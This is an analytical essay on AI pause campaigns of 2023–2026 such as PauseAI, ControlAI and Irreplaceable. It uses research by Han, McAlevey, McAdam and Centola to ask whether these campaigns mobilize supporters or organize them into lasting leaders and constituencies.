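# Organizing and mobilizing in digitally networked movements, and the case of AI pause campaigns

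## The campaigns for an AI pause and the question about their capacity

Movements that form over the internet can bring very large crowds into the streets within days. Many of them have then found it hard to reach decisions, change tactics or keep the people who came, and researchers have studied why since the protest wave of 2011. The campaigns for a pause in AI development are a recent case to compare with those movements. They started with a handful of people in 2023, grew for three years, and suddenly gained a wave of supporters in September 2026, after employees of leading AI companies warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. How much the campaigns can do with that support depends on their capacity, meaning what a movement is able to do rather than what it has done on one occasion.

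### What a pause would be

The campaigns concern the most capable general-purpose models, which people in the field call frontier AI. PauseAI, an international group, says in its *About Us* that it aims to halt frontier development until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. The halt would stop the training of stronger models but leave existing ones in use.

PauseAI believes the halt has to be international. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that many companies and governments stay in the race because they expect the others to continue, so only a treaty that binds everyone can end it. (Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the essay is partly an appeal for funds.) Their proposed treaty would forbid training the most capable systems, provide ways to check compliance, and create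 a permanent body to enforce the ban. They think it needs five things first: a visible public mandate, a consensus among experts and leaders that pausing is right, enough willing governments to make staying outside unattractive, a technical and legal framework ready for use, and the ability to turn a triggering event into political action. PauseAI offers to help with the mandate, the willing governments and the response to the event, and leaves the rest mostly to policy organizations and scientists.

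Campaigners have also made a much smaller demand. Before a London march in February 2026, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle" by saying they would stop if every competitor stopped at the same time and independent auditors monitored both companies and countries. A chief executive gives up little by agreeing, since these conditions may never be met. The demand is therefore winnable, but winning it would not by itself slow AI development. PauseAI (2026) presented it as a first step toward binding international regulation.

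### Who campaigns for one

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold because he feared that AI might end human existence. He and the first members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries, and it now links national groups in countries including Nigeria and Australia under a small leadership team and a board. It has done this with few resources, which da Rui and Fournes put at under $600,000 over three years.

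PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore directs, shares PauseAI's name and central demand. PauseAI lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. However, da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, and they exclude it from their account. Evidence about one organization is therefore weak evidence about the other.

ControlAI focuses mostly on politicians. It briefs them, drafts policy and wants binding rules that would stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans. It was already active in autumn 2023, when Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a smaller group with a few billboards in London, noted that ControlAI was running the bigger campaign there.

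Two American groups have easily confused names. Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area formed Stop AI in 2024. Unlike PauseAI, it wants a permanent ban rather than a pause. Its members have used civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's doors. Stop the AI Race is a separate campaign against the competition between AI companies. It joined the American protests of October 2026 as a partner, and one of its organizers, Max Blair, spoke outside OpenAI's headquarters.

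Pull the Plug is a British group that had formed by February 2026, when it organized the London march with PauseAI's UK group. Its *About Us* page describes a non-violent grassroots movement that is not against technology or AI. The group wants the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make decisions about AI that bind the government. Such an assembly might or might not choose a pause.

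The newest group is Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and the heads of national labor unions. It launched in August 2026 to seek federal legislation, as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported. It took the word "freeze" in its slogan from the campaign against nuclear weapons of the early 1980s. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names eighteen partners, among them the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and the Women's March. Irreplaceable could start by asking other organizations for their members, whereas PauseAI had to find its members one at a time.

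PauseAI's leaders see a division of labor among the campaigns. They borrow the idea from Bill Moyer, a movement strategist who held that lasting movements need citizens, reformers, rebels and "change agents", who organize the citizens. They see ControlAI as a reformer, PauseAI as a change agent, and groups that build on general hostility to AI as rebels. The rebels' tone worries them. These roles are less distinct at protests. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes told a London crowd in February that the groups present did not agree on everything and had concerns ranging from safety to labor and art, but shared the wish to slow down.

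### The autumn of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

Warnings from inside the companies came the following week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether safety methods hold up, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 10 September that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of improvement on 12 September, and on 14 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named loss of control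 to AI as one of two outcomes to avoid. Irreplaceable gathered these statements at the top of its sign-up page. Campaigners had made the same argument as outsiders for three years, and could now quote the people building the systems.

PauseAI UK was protesting outside Downing Street by 15 September, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the group's campaign within days. Its director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only he and the man who called the group's first protest, in 2023, had attended it. Volunteers did some of the work. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one of them, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had suspended her degree and helped arrange an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation.

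On 20 October Irreplaceable held a national walkout, with rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. Demonstrations followed on 14 and 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that at the 21 November rally PauseAI demanded a moratorium on advanced AI systems until safety checks and democratic controls exist, and called the rally its largest yet.

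The season's last event, on 5 December, was a march through London from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Pull the Plug organized it, with the climate group Extinction Rebellion as co-organizer in Mills's account. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for democratic oversight and regulation, not a pause, and listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage as reasons to come. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reported that residents of north Devon had traveled there by coach to oppose a data center near their town, and that one of them, a farmer, talked about drought. Counting everyone who protested over AI that autumn would therefore overstate the number who protested for a pause.

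### Why agreement in a poll is not yet a constituency

The most reliable polling from the same weeks comes from the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The sample was drawn at random from a standing panel, and the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI development in the United States was too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. The question covered only pace, however, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want retraining for workers, or nothing in particular, rather than a pause.

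Other polls came closer to the campaigns' demands. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered US voters at the end of September and defined superintelligent AI for them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Given this definition, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Results on the pause itself were mixed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a large majority for the bill on 10 September. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it. The two results may be compatible, since the bill's pause is temporary and respondents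 could see it as a way of slowing down. But a pause is a stop while it lasts, and support for one probably depends a good deal on whether people hear "pause" or "stop".

Even if the most favorable figure is right and two-thirds of voters agree with the campaigns, politicians could still safely ignore them. A constituency here means voters who care about an issue, whom politicians can identify and count, and who may vote on it. A national poll shows only that people hold an opinion when an interviewer raises the subject. A member of Congress cannot learn from it which people in the district hold that opinion, or whether any of them would remember it on election day.

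The AP-NORC results give a further reason for doubt. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither, so a candidate could not have expected to gain much from the issue by party label alone. The worried majority also had more than one concern. Roughly eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He is on the campaigns' side of the poll, but a treaty on training runs might not address his concern.

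In an older example from Britain, ControlAI and the polling firm YouGov found in autumn 2023 that 60% of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. These results should be treated with some caution because ControlAI is a campaign group. Even so, no such ban was introduced in the three years after the poll.

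Da Rui and Fournes explain the gap through a politician's incentives. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it, and does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a growing industry and her voters never write to her about AI. They also cite a real case from a conference that PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, where the Green member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. On their reading, she might have gone further if people who could vote for or against her had written to her, but not if she had heard a better argument.

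One politician's remark is weak evidence for a whole strategy, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. Their account explains why private agreement produces so little action, but it does not show that an organized constituency would produce more. AI policy also faces pressures that no constituency in a single country can remove. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it, and Mousicos noted at the end of October that no federal AI law had passed.

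### The question

If the campaigns lack a constituency, somebody has to build one from the people who arrived in September, most of whom came through a web page. Irreplaceable asked visitors to sign up for the walkout first and promised to tell them later where the nearest site was. On the form for the December march, Pull The Plug asked for a postcode and let people pick a bloc to march with, such as climate, student or trade union. PauseAI offers tools that let a supporter register concern in about a minute. These methods make joining quick and easy, and they let a few staff members handle a crowd that would once have needed a network of local branches.

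Earlier movements recruited in the same way. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and other scholars found that movements that assembled easily often struggled afterward, with no accepted way to settle disagreements, a habit of repeating the first tactic that worked, and supporters who left once news coverage faded. Do the groups campaigning for an AI pause share those weaknesses?

They might not, since PauseAI has named leaders, national chapters and, since June 2025, its own training events, and Irreplaceable has union support. Da Rui and Fournes write that the capacity to turn a sudden opening into political change "has to exist before the window opens", and they think PauseAI has built only part of it. When they wrote, the group had enough money to last until October 2026, one month after the opening came.

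## The difference between mobilizing and organizing

The people who signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September 2026 could add to its capacity in different ways, depending on what the group asks of them next. It could ask all of them to email their member of Parliament, which takes little more than a mailing list. Or it could teach some of them to run local groups and to decide with others what those groups should do. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han calls the first approach mobilizing and the second organizing. Han examines why some civic associations attract and keep active members while others with the same cause and similar people do not.

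### Lone wolves, mobilizers and organizers

Han first distinguishes campaigners by where they expect their power to come from. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science website, she said that "lone wolves" rely on information, while mobilizers and organizers rely on people.

A lone wolf becomes an expert on the issue, writes legal briefs or comments on proposed rules, and lobbies politicians personally. Lone wolves choose their own actions and ask almost nothing of other members. The group gains a document and one well-informed person, but loses most of its ability to campaign if that person leaves. In *Building activism*, Martin considers the approach usually ineffective because few people stay committed on their own and some goals need collective action.

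In mobilizing, staff or a few core members choose the action, such as a petition or a rally, and try to get as many people as possible to take part. They look for people who already agree and make it easy to join in. Han calls this transactional, since people will do something small for a group if the benefit to them outweighs the effort. By the end, the group has gathered its signatures or drawn its crowd, and usually has a longer contact list. The people on the list may be no better at campaigning than before, and may never have met each other.

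Organizers look for members who might lead, ask them to take responsibility for a result, and help them learn how to achieve it. The members decide at least how to pursue that result. For example, an organizer might ask a volunteer to bring thirty people to a public hearing and let the volunteer decide how. Han calls this transformational because it aims to change what members want to do and can do. If it works, the group has more people who can plan the next campaign and recruit for it.

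According to Joy Cushman, a campaign director whom Han quotes, organizers choose both to engage other people and to invest in their development, while mobilizers make only the first choice and lone wolves make neither.

Han does not treat mobilizing as a mistake. David Karpf, a scholar of online advocacy, defends it in *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (Stepick, Rule and colleagues, 2015), a set of responses to Han's book. He argues that a campaign sometimes needs many people to do one simple thing, and that a group with few supporters will struggle to find members to develop. Most groups mix the approaches to some degree.

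### Han's comparison of twelve chapters

Much of what makes a group active is outside its control, including where it works and who lives there. Han wanted to know whether the group's own behavior mattered too. She chose two national associations whose local chapters were fairly independent, and compared the chapters within each. She called the associations People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors to keep them anonymous.

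Han compared six pairs of chapters, three in each association, according to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary for organizers in the effective altruism movement. The two chapters in a pair worked on similar issues in similar communities and recruited similar people, but one got more of them involved. Over two years, Han interviewed chapter leaders, collected surveys and watched the chapters at work. Because both chapters in a pair belonged to the same association, its name and national mission could not explain the difference in involvement.

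The most active chapters both mobilized and organized. They used public events to press their demands and find potential leaders, then trained them to mobilize others.

Their leaders also described different activities. In People for the Environment, all three high-engagement chapters held events that mixed politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides, and none of the low-engagement chapters did. Two of the high-engagement chapters held regular evenings when members gathered to phone other members. One that Han watched began with fifteen to thirty minutes of snacks and conversation, and a volunteer who had finished his calls stayed to support his friends. Volunteers in these chapters helped plan the events they attended. The low-engagement chapters tended to offer tasks people could do alone, such as writing for the newsletter or maintaining the website. In one of them, an interviewee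 said the staff person told activists what to do "so that it's easy for them".

A lack of social events could be a result of low engagement as well as a cause. Han reports that low-engagement chapters held fewer activities partly because too few people would have come to make a happy hour worthwhile. She also compared what leaders mentioned in interviews, which is not a full record of what their chapters did.

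Six pairs is also a small sample, and researchers can match chapters only on what they can observe. One of two similar chapters may have attracted a few unusually energetic people, or had a founder with many friends. Those people would explain both the organizing and the high turnout, so a chapter that copied their methods would gain less than the comparison suggests.

The sociologist Edward Walker doubted how much groups choose their approach, since money, their leaders' habits and the examples available to copy all influence it. Han's findings partly support this. In *Civic Associations and Political Activism in Health & Environmental Politics* (Han, 2013), she wrote that associations invest deeply in members only when they have to. Cushman, reading the book, found that leaders turned to organizing either when the work became too much for a few people or when a change in the public mood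 suddenly brought in many volunteers and a lot of money. The second situation is close to what happened to PauseAI UK in September 2026. According to Han, neither situation was enough to make a chapter organize, because its leaders' experience and beliefs about power also mattered.

Most of the people in Han's study were white and middle or upper class, as she acknowledged in her reply to the responses, so the results may not carry over to other groups. Her comparison also measured how active chapters were, not whether they won. A chapter with a hundred active volunteers can still lose every vote, and Cushman refers to a chapter that won just by submitting a legal brief. The study is decent evidence on how groups keep people active, but a campaign that wants a treaty needs a further argument that active members will lead to a change in policy.

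### The experiments on relational appeals

In *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, Han (2016) reported three field experiments she ran with an organization that campaigned for health care reform. Each tested whether people respond better to a request that treats them as someone the group knows. Han assigned people to treatments at random, which let her account for differences in who had joined.

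In the first, Han divided the organization's 3,750 members into three groups and emailed them a request to sign a pledge. One group received a standard appeal. The second received the same appeal with a paragraph thanking them for views they had shared in the past, and the third received an appeal that repeated their own words from an earlier survey. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that 3.7% of the first group signed, 8.9% of the second and 11.0% of the third. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 46, 111 and 138 people out of 1,250. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the standard email and the other two, but it might explain the gap between the second and third groups. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from mentioning past contact, and quoting people's own words may have added little.

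In the second experiment, new members got an email asking them to recruit three other people to sign a petition. According to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*, those whose email mentioned that they were new were three times as likely as the others to recruit someone.

In the third experiment, callers phoned people who had attended an event and invited them to another. With some of them, the caller first asked how the earlier event had gone and what could be better. This raised turnout a good deal, but the published summaries give different figures. Magee gives 1.4% for the ordinary call and 11.0% for the longer one, while Commons Library gives 12.5% and 42%. The percentages may have different bases, such as everyone on the call list in one case and only those who answered in the other, but neither summary states its base. The longer call produced roughly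 eight times the turnout by Magee's figures and about three times by Commons Library's. Magee does not give the number of participants for the second or third experiment, and 1.4% of a modest call list would be a handful of people, so the size of this effect is quite uncertain.

All three experiments measured one response to one request, so they tested ways to mobilize people better. An email can also refer to a relationship that barely exists, and the Commons Library reviewer worried that campaigners would use such appeals as tricks. An earlier experiment of Han's, published in 2009, suggests that the worry is reasonable, because a personal story increased donations from people who had no relationship with the campaign. Her assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support a clean water campaign. When the assistant added a short, memorized story about playing near a lake as a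 child, 68% donated, compared with 49% without the story.

The debriefing call comes closest to organizing, because the caller asked people to reflect on what they had done, as active chapters did with their volunteers. But the experiment still measured attendance at the next meeting. The experiments support Han's claim that people do more for a group that seems to know them, but they do not test whether coaching turns volunteers into leaders.

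### McAlevey's ranking and the structure test

Jane McAlevey worked for many years as a union organizer and negotiator before earning a doctorate. In *No Shortcuts* (2016), she argues that American unions and progressive movements had been losing ground for four decades because they had shifted from organizing to mobilizing. She divides campaigns into advocacy, mobilizing and organizing.

In advocacy, professionals such as lawyers, pollsters and lobbyists do the work, and ordinary people have no real part in it. ControlAI's briefings for politicians would count as advocacy. This category overlaps with Han's lone wolf, although a lone wolf may be an unpaid volunteer and an advocacy group may employ a hundred people. Mobilizing brings in large numbers of people, but professional staff still direct them. In organizing, ordinary people help work out who holds power over the decision, design the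 strategy, and take part in the negotiations.

McAlevey ranks advocacy, mobilizing and organizing by the theory of power behind each. Advocates assume elites will always make the decisions, so they try to persuade them or replace them with friendlier ones. Mobilizers make the same assumption but use crowds as a threat. Organizers think ordinary people can hold power themselves, as workers do when an employer cannot operate without them. She concedes that advocacy wins small advances, but believes only organizing can seriously challenge the unequal distribution of power in the United States.

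A union that believes its members have this kind of power needs to test that belief before it calls a strike. McAlevey's method is the structure test, a series of actions that each require more commitment and risk than the last. Rutgers' *How Jane McAlevey Transformed Labor Movement* lists attending a meeting, wearing a button to work and joining a walkout as examples. The union passes only if a supermajority of all the workers takes part, ideally 90% or more, according to *Passing the structure test*, an article on unions in higher education.

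Suppose 350 of a hospital's 400 nurses wear the union button, but on one ward only 10 of 40 do. The union has learned that its support is strong overall but weak on that ward, and probably also that the person it took for a leader there cannot persuade colleagues to join in. McAlevey wants organizers to know by name which workers can sway which others, and to have evidence for it.

McAlevey contrasts structure tests with polls. In an interview with The Nation, she described two votes as structure tests that American unions had failed. In Michigan, the unions could not persuade most union households to vote for collective bargaining, and in Wisconsin they did not persuade enough of them to remove an anti-union governor. Members who would have told a pollster that they supported their union did not necessarily vote with it. The Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast have not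 faced a test of this kind.

Han recommends combining mobilizing with organizing, whereas McAlevey ranks organizing far above mobilizing. They disagree less than this suggests, because they studied different situations. In a passage that the Leading Change Network has republished, McAlevey points out that everyone in Han's groups had chosen to join. A union organizer has to win over a workforce that the employer selected, including people who dislike unions. McAlevey therefore prefers "organic leaders", whom coworkers already trust, to the activists who come forward first. A strike by an enthusiastic third of the workforce will probably fail, but an environmental chapter that grows from thirty active members to sixty has clearly succeeded, and mobilizing can help it grow.

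McAlevey's historical argument is weaker than her account of strikes. It rests on a dozen case studies, which can show how organizing won in particular places but not that its decline caused forty years of losses. McAlevey herself describes other causes, such as trade rules that put American factory workers in competition with people earning a dollar a day, and courts that weakened labor and civil rights law.

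AI pause campaigns resemble Han's associations more than McAlevey's unions. Their members chose to join, and most have no labor to withhold from an AI company. The campaigns also lack a list of everyone whose participation they need, which a structure test requires. A campaign could still give its supporters in one electoral district a series of increasingly difficult tasks and count how many complete each. This would show how committed those supporters were, but little about the rest of the district.

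### Cases on the border

Suppose a campaign collects signatures online, and a volunteer later phones the people who signed. Collecting signatures is mobilizing, and so is the call if the volunteer only asks for another signature. The volunteer starts organizing when they ask why the person signed, invite them to host a meeting and offer to help with it.

The call may affect the caller differently. Melissa Michelson, another respondent to Han's book, retells the story of Dale, a doctor who started as a phone bank volunteer. Other leaders then asked him to run a phone bank and taught him how. Dale's phone bank mobilized the people who answered its calls, but teaching him to run it was organizing.

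In *When Canvassers Became Activists*, Carpenter and Moore (2014) examined more than 8,500 antislavery petitions sent to Congress between 1833 and 1845. Women gathered at least 50% more signatures than men who carried the same requests in the same places. Carpenter and Moore argue that canvassing gave these women skills and contacts that helped them in their later activism. A petition can therefore develop the people who carry it even if it does little for those who sign. It makes more sense to ask what a campaign did for a particular person than to classify petitions as a whole as either mobilizing or organizing.

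A training session that teaches volunteers a script and forbids them to depart from it is harder to classify, but on balance it is mobilizing. Although it develops a skill, which is part of Han's definition of organizing, Commons Library explains in its summary of her book that mobilizers coach people too. They teach technique, whereas organizers also help volunteers reflect on their experience and give them some say in how to reach the goal. Volunteers who know only the script are interchangeable and will not know what to do when it stops working. The session could still be a first step toward organizing.

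Voice for Indi, which campaigned for an independent candidate in Australia's 2013 election, gave its volunteers far more freedom. After signing a statement of values, they could do more or less whatever they thought would help. Some of them heard that a local florist was short of customers, so they raised $200, bought hundreds of flowers and gave them to elderly residents. A central office would be unlikely to script such an activity. The candidate won, but we can't tell from one victory how much the volunteers' freedom contributed.

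Calling people organizers does not make them organizers either. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016) sent private messages asking an advocacy group's Twitter followers to sign a petition. They addressed some as "followers" and others as "organizers", and found no evidence that the label affected who signed.

The same experiments help show that the distinction doesn't depend on whether a campaign is online or offline. The private messages raised support for the petition considerably and the public tweets had no effect, though both went out on the same network. In Han's study, every chapter, active or not, sent online alerts to its members. The enormous marches before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Martin gives as an example of mobilizing, took place in the street. Walker notes that Han thinks real organizing can also happen online. An example would be a weekly video call at which local leaders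 plan their own campaign.

Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign both mobilized and organized people on a very large scale. It was famous for its software and data, but Han told Good Authority that it also trained 30,000 volunteers to lead 10,000 neighborhood teams, which brought in 2.2 million volunteers. That is one leader for about every 73 volunteers. At the same ratio, a group that wanted to turn 30,000 new sign-ups into active volunteers would need around 400 leaders.

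Digital tools make it tempting to skip the slow work of organizing. Collecting a thousand signatures used to take weeks, but a good email to the right list can now do it in hours. Donors also may not want to pay for organizing. Karpf once chaired a program at the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, that funded organizers in the twenty most promising places. The program met its goals and the local chapters liked it, but it closed after a few years because the large donors it depended on did not value it.

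PauseAI UK's online platform, where volunteers claim tasks, shares features with both mobilizing and organizing. It gives volunteers more choice than an email with a single link. However, picking a task from a list is a much smaller decision than settling what the campaign should do, and a task that one person claims and finishes alone resembles the work that Han found in the less active chapters. The platform would support organizing if volunteers could propose tasks, take them on in teams, and talk to somebody afterward about how they went. It could also help the group find future leaders. Finishing five tasks in a month shows more commitment than signing a petition, and a coordinator could phone a volunteer who has done so and offer them something bigger to run.

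## How organizing turns members into leaders

A volunteer who finishes five tasks and gets a phone call about something bigger is only partway to becoming a leader. Organizers usually begin with a private conversation, give the person a task that matters, discuss how it went, and eventually put them in charge of a team. Every step takes an experienced person's time, so a fast-growing group will be tempted to skip some of them.

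### From a first conversation to a team

In a one-to-one conversation, an organizer can find out why someone came and what they might be willing to do. PauseAI's guide for local organizers recommends having one with each new volunteer. The organizer asks about the volunteer's interests and motives, explains what the local group wants to achieve, and suggests a role. The guide's sample roles include dealing with local journalists and speaking and recruiting at other groups' meetings. By the end, the volunteer should know what they are responsible for and what to do next. A sign-up form could collect some of this information, but it would probably miss experience that a volunteer didn't think worth mentioning, such as having run a school's parents' association.

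A new member's first task should be one where it matters who does it. In the Scholars Strategy Network podcast interview *Organizing for Leadership*, Han recalls volunteering for a political campaign in high school and spending an afternoon calling one number after another and reading the same script. She did not want to go back. She suggests that people judge an organization by whether it would matter if they, in particular, did not show up.

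Han also describes two environmental groups that wanted supporters to write letters to local newspapers. One built a template, so supporters only had to add their name and pick a paper from a list. The other asked who wanted to write, then paired each volunteer with someone nearby to draft a letter together. The second method surely produced fewer letters for the same effort, but its volunteers met another member and wrote something of their own.

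The next step is coaching, and PauseAI's Australian chapter shows how it can help. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes' essay, one of the chapter's founders recalls spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and being "woeful" at the first meeting with a politician's staff. New volunteers can now start from sample emails, and an experienced volunteer will join their first meeting or talk it over with them afterward. If a volunteer doesn't feel up to the meeting, the chapter will send someone else, so the meeting still happens but the volunteer is no better prepared for the next one.

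The last step is to give a member a team to lead. In *Groundbreakers* (2014), Elizabeth McKenna and Han describe how Barack Obama's presidential campaigns did this. In a traditional campaign, paid field organizers spend much of their time contacting voters. Starting in 2008, Obama's field organizers instead looked for volunteers who could lead neighborhood teams, and tried out likely leaders on smaller jobs first. Each leader then built a team whose members took charge of parts of the work such as phone calls, door-knocking or data. The team also recruited other volunteers to contact their own neighbors.

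Alex Waters had been quadriplegic since a diving accident in college. When the campaign tried to recruit him as an organizer, he said he could not knock on doors or dial a phone. The recruiters told him that volunteers would do that and that his job was to develop them. Han told Scholars Strategy Network that Waters became one of the campaign's most successful organizers by the numbers.

Han says the 30,000 team leaders of the 2012 campaign gave at least ten hours a week on average, which together equals the work of at least 7,500 full-time employees. She thinks they kept coming because the campaign held teams responsible for real results and because the volunteers grew loyal to each other. A tired volunteer knew that staying home might mean missing a target in a state the campaign could lose. One woman considered leaving when her husband was having chemotherapy, but she felt she could not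 let her team down, and the team moved its work into her house.

Parts of this would be hard for a pause campaign to copy. Obama's campaign had a lot of money, a fixed election day and a measurable target for each team. Its teams decided how to reach voters, but not what the candidate stood for. A local PauseAI group might write fifty letters to Congress, as the guide's sample plan proposes, and still have little idea whether it is any closer to a treaty.

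### What groups with trained leaders have won

Han, McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa looked more directly at political results in *Prisms of the People* (2021), a study of six American organizations that had gained unusual influence for people with little money or status. In Arizona, a coalition formed to resist a harsh state immigration law and held a 104-day protest in Phoenix in 2010. Its members later registered voters and contested elections. A faith-based group in Cincinnati helped win a 2016 vote on public money for preschool, and an organization in Virginia helped restore voting rights to people with felony convictions.

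The book judges a group's power by changes in its standing with decision-makers, not by how many members it has or how many events it holds. The evidence included laws and ballots won, the group's position in the network of people who shape policy, and changes in how politicians talked about its issue. This is a better measure than attendance, because a group can draw a large crowd even when no one in government needs to respond to it.

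They concluded that these groups had their internal structure in common. Leaders had a base of members who were committed to each other and would follow them from one fight to the next, and the members could hold the leaders to account. The title compares such a group to a prism because its structure determines what people's participation produces. A leader with a base like this can also turn down a poor offer, because the members will still be there next month.

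However, the book covers these six groups because they had succeeded. Other groups may have trained leaders just as carefully and lost, and a study of winners would not include them. The six groups also won their victories from city and state governments, and none attempted anything like an international treaty. The book therefore makes it plausible that developed leaders help a group win, but it doesn't show how often they do.

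### Why costly action depends on personal ties

Organizers put so much effort into relationships partly because agreeing with a cause is a poor predictor of who will make sacrifices for it. The sociologist Doug McAdam found unusually good data on this in the records of Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The work was dangerous, and Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers there in June, as the first volunteers were arriving.

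In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam compared 720 Freedom Summer applicants who went with 241 who withdrew, about a quarter of the total. Because everyone had volunteered for the same project, he could examine how people who acted differed from people who had only said they would. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more numerous ties to others who were going. The two groups did not differ in strength of belief. *Activism and social linkages* (2017) quotes McAdam's later book on the project, in which he writes that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to it than the no-shows.

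He also found that the volunteers who were still politically active years later had kept closer ties to organizations and to other activists. Cause and effect are harder to separate here, since people who stay active keep meeting other activists. The original comparison has a milder version of this problem, because experienced campaigners have more friends in the movement but may also be braver or more determined in ways an application form would not reveal.

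Social ties can even come before belief. Han told Scholars Strategy Network about research by the sociologist Ziad Munson on Americans who protested outside abortion clinics. When they first joined the movement, 47% of them either supported abortion rights or had no view. Many had joined for social reasons, such as wanting to make friends in a new town, and acquired their convictions later. PauseAI may also need some members to develop their convictions after joining. A founding director of its Australian organization estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

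Damon Centola, who studies how behavior spreads, ran experiments in which participants did not choose their own contacts, so that their choice of friends would not skew the results. A single contact is enough to pass on news, but people may adopt a new behavior only after several of their contacts have done so, a pattern Centola calls complex contagion. News therefore travels fastest through acquaintances who link distant groups, while complex contagion needs clusters of people who know each other, because a person in a cluster is likely to hear from two or three others who have already acted.

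Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each a set of anonymous "health buddies". In some networks the buddies were clustered, so a person's buddies were also connected to each other. In others the links were random. Whenever someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email about it. About 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. Centola assigned people to their positions at random, so differences between them could not easily explain the gap.

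The behavior still reached more than a third of people in the random networks, so repeated contact helped but was not essential. Da Rui and Fournes cite Centola's later book for the claim that people take a public stand that is controversial or demands sacrifice only after repeated contact through trusted ties. The 2010 experiment is good evidence that repetition matters, but it did not test trust, since the buddies were strangers, and registering took almost no effort. McAdam's study covers trust and real danger, but without random assignment. Together, the two studies make a reasonable but incomplete case for the claim.

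PauseAI's volunteers rarely face dangers like those in Mississippi. They mostly risk their time, and sometimes their reputation at work. Da Rui and Fournes accept that light actions such as sending an email can spread through weak ties, but they point out that ties can also hold people back, for example when a volunteer's colleagues find the subject embarrassing. On their account, whether someone joins depends on the balance between the people who make joining feel natural and the people who make it feel odd, and a local group improves that balance. Ten new supporters can help each other this way when they live in one city rather than ten. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group launches a local group only once a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers.

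### How quickly trained leaders could multiply

If organizers can train people who go on to train others, a small group could become a large one without hiring many staff. The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real campaign. A group starts with ten organizers. Every half-year, each of them trains two people, half of the trainees stay active as organizers, and a fifth of the existing organizers leave. The number of organizers is then multiplied each half-year by

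1 − 0.2 + (2 × 0.5) = 1.8

After two years the group has about 105 organizers. If only a tenth of the trainees stay, the multiplier is 1 − 0.2 + (2 × 0.1) = 1, and the group still has ten organizers. It could accurately report to donors that it had trained eighty people in that time.

In another, less obvious kind of failure, half of the trainees might stay and run good local groups but never train anyone. Only the original ten would then do any training, and a fifth of them would leave every half-year.

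| Time | Half stay and train others | A tenth stay and train others | Half stay but train nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 year | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| 18 months | 58 | 10 | 24 |
| 2 years | 105 | 10 | 25 |

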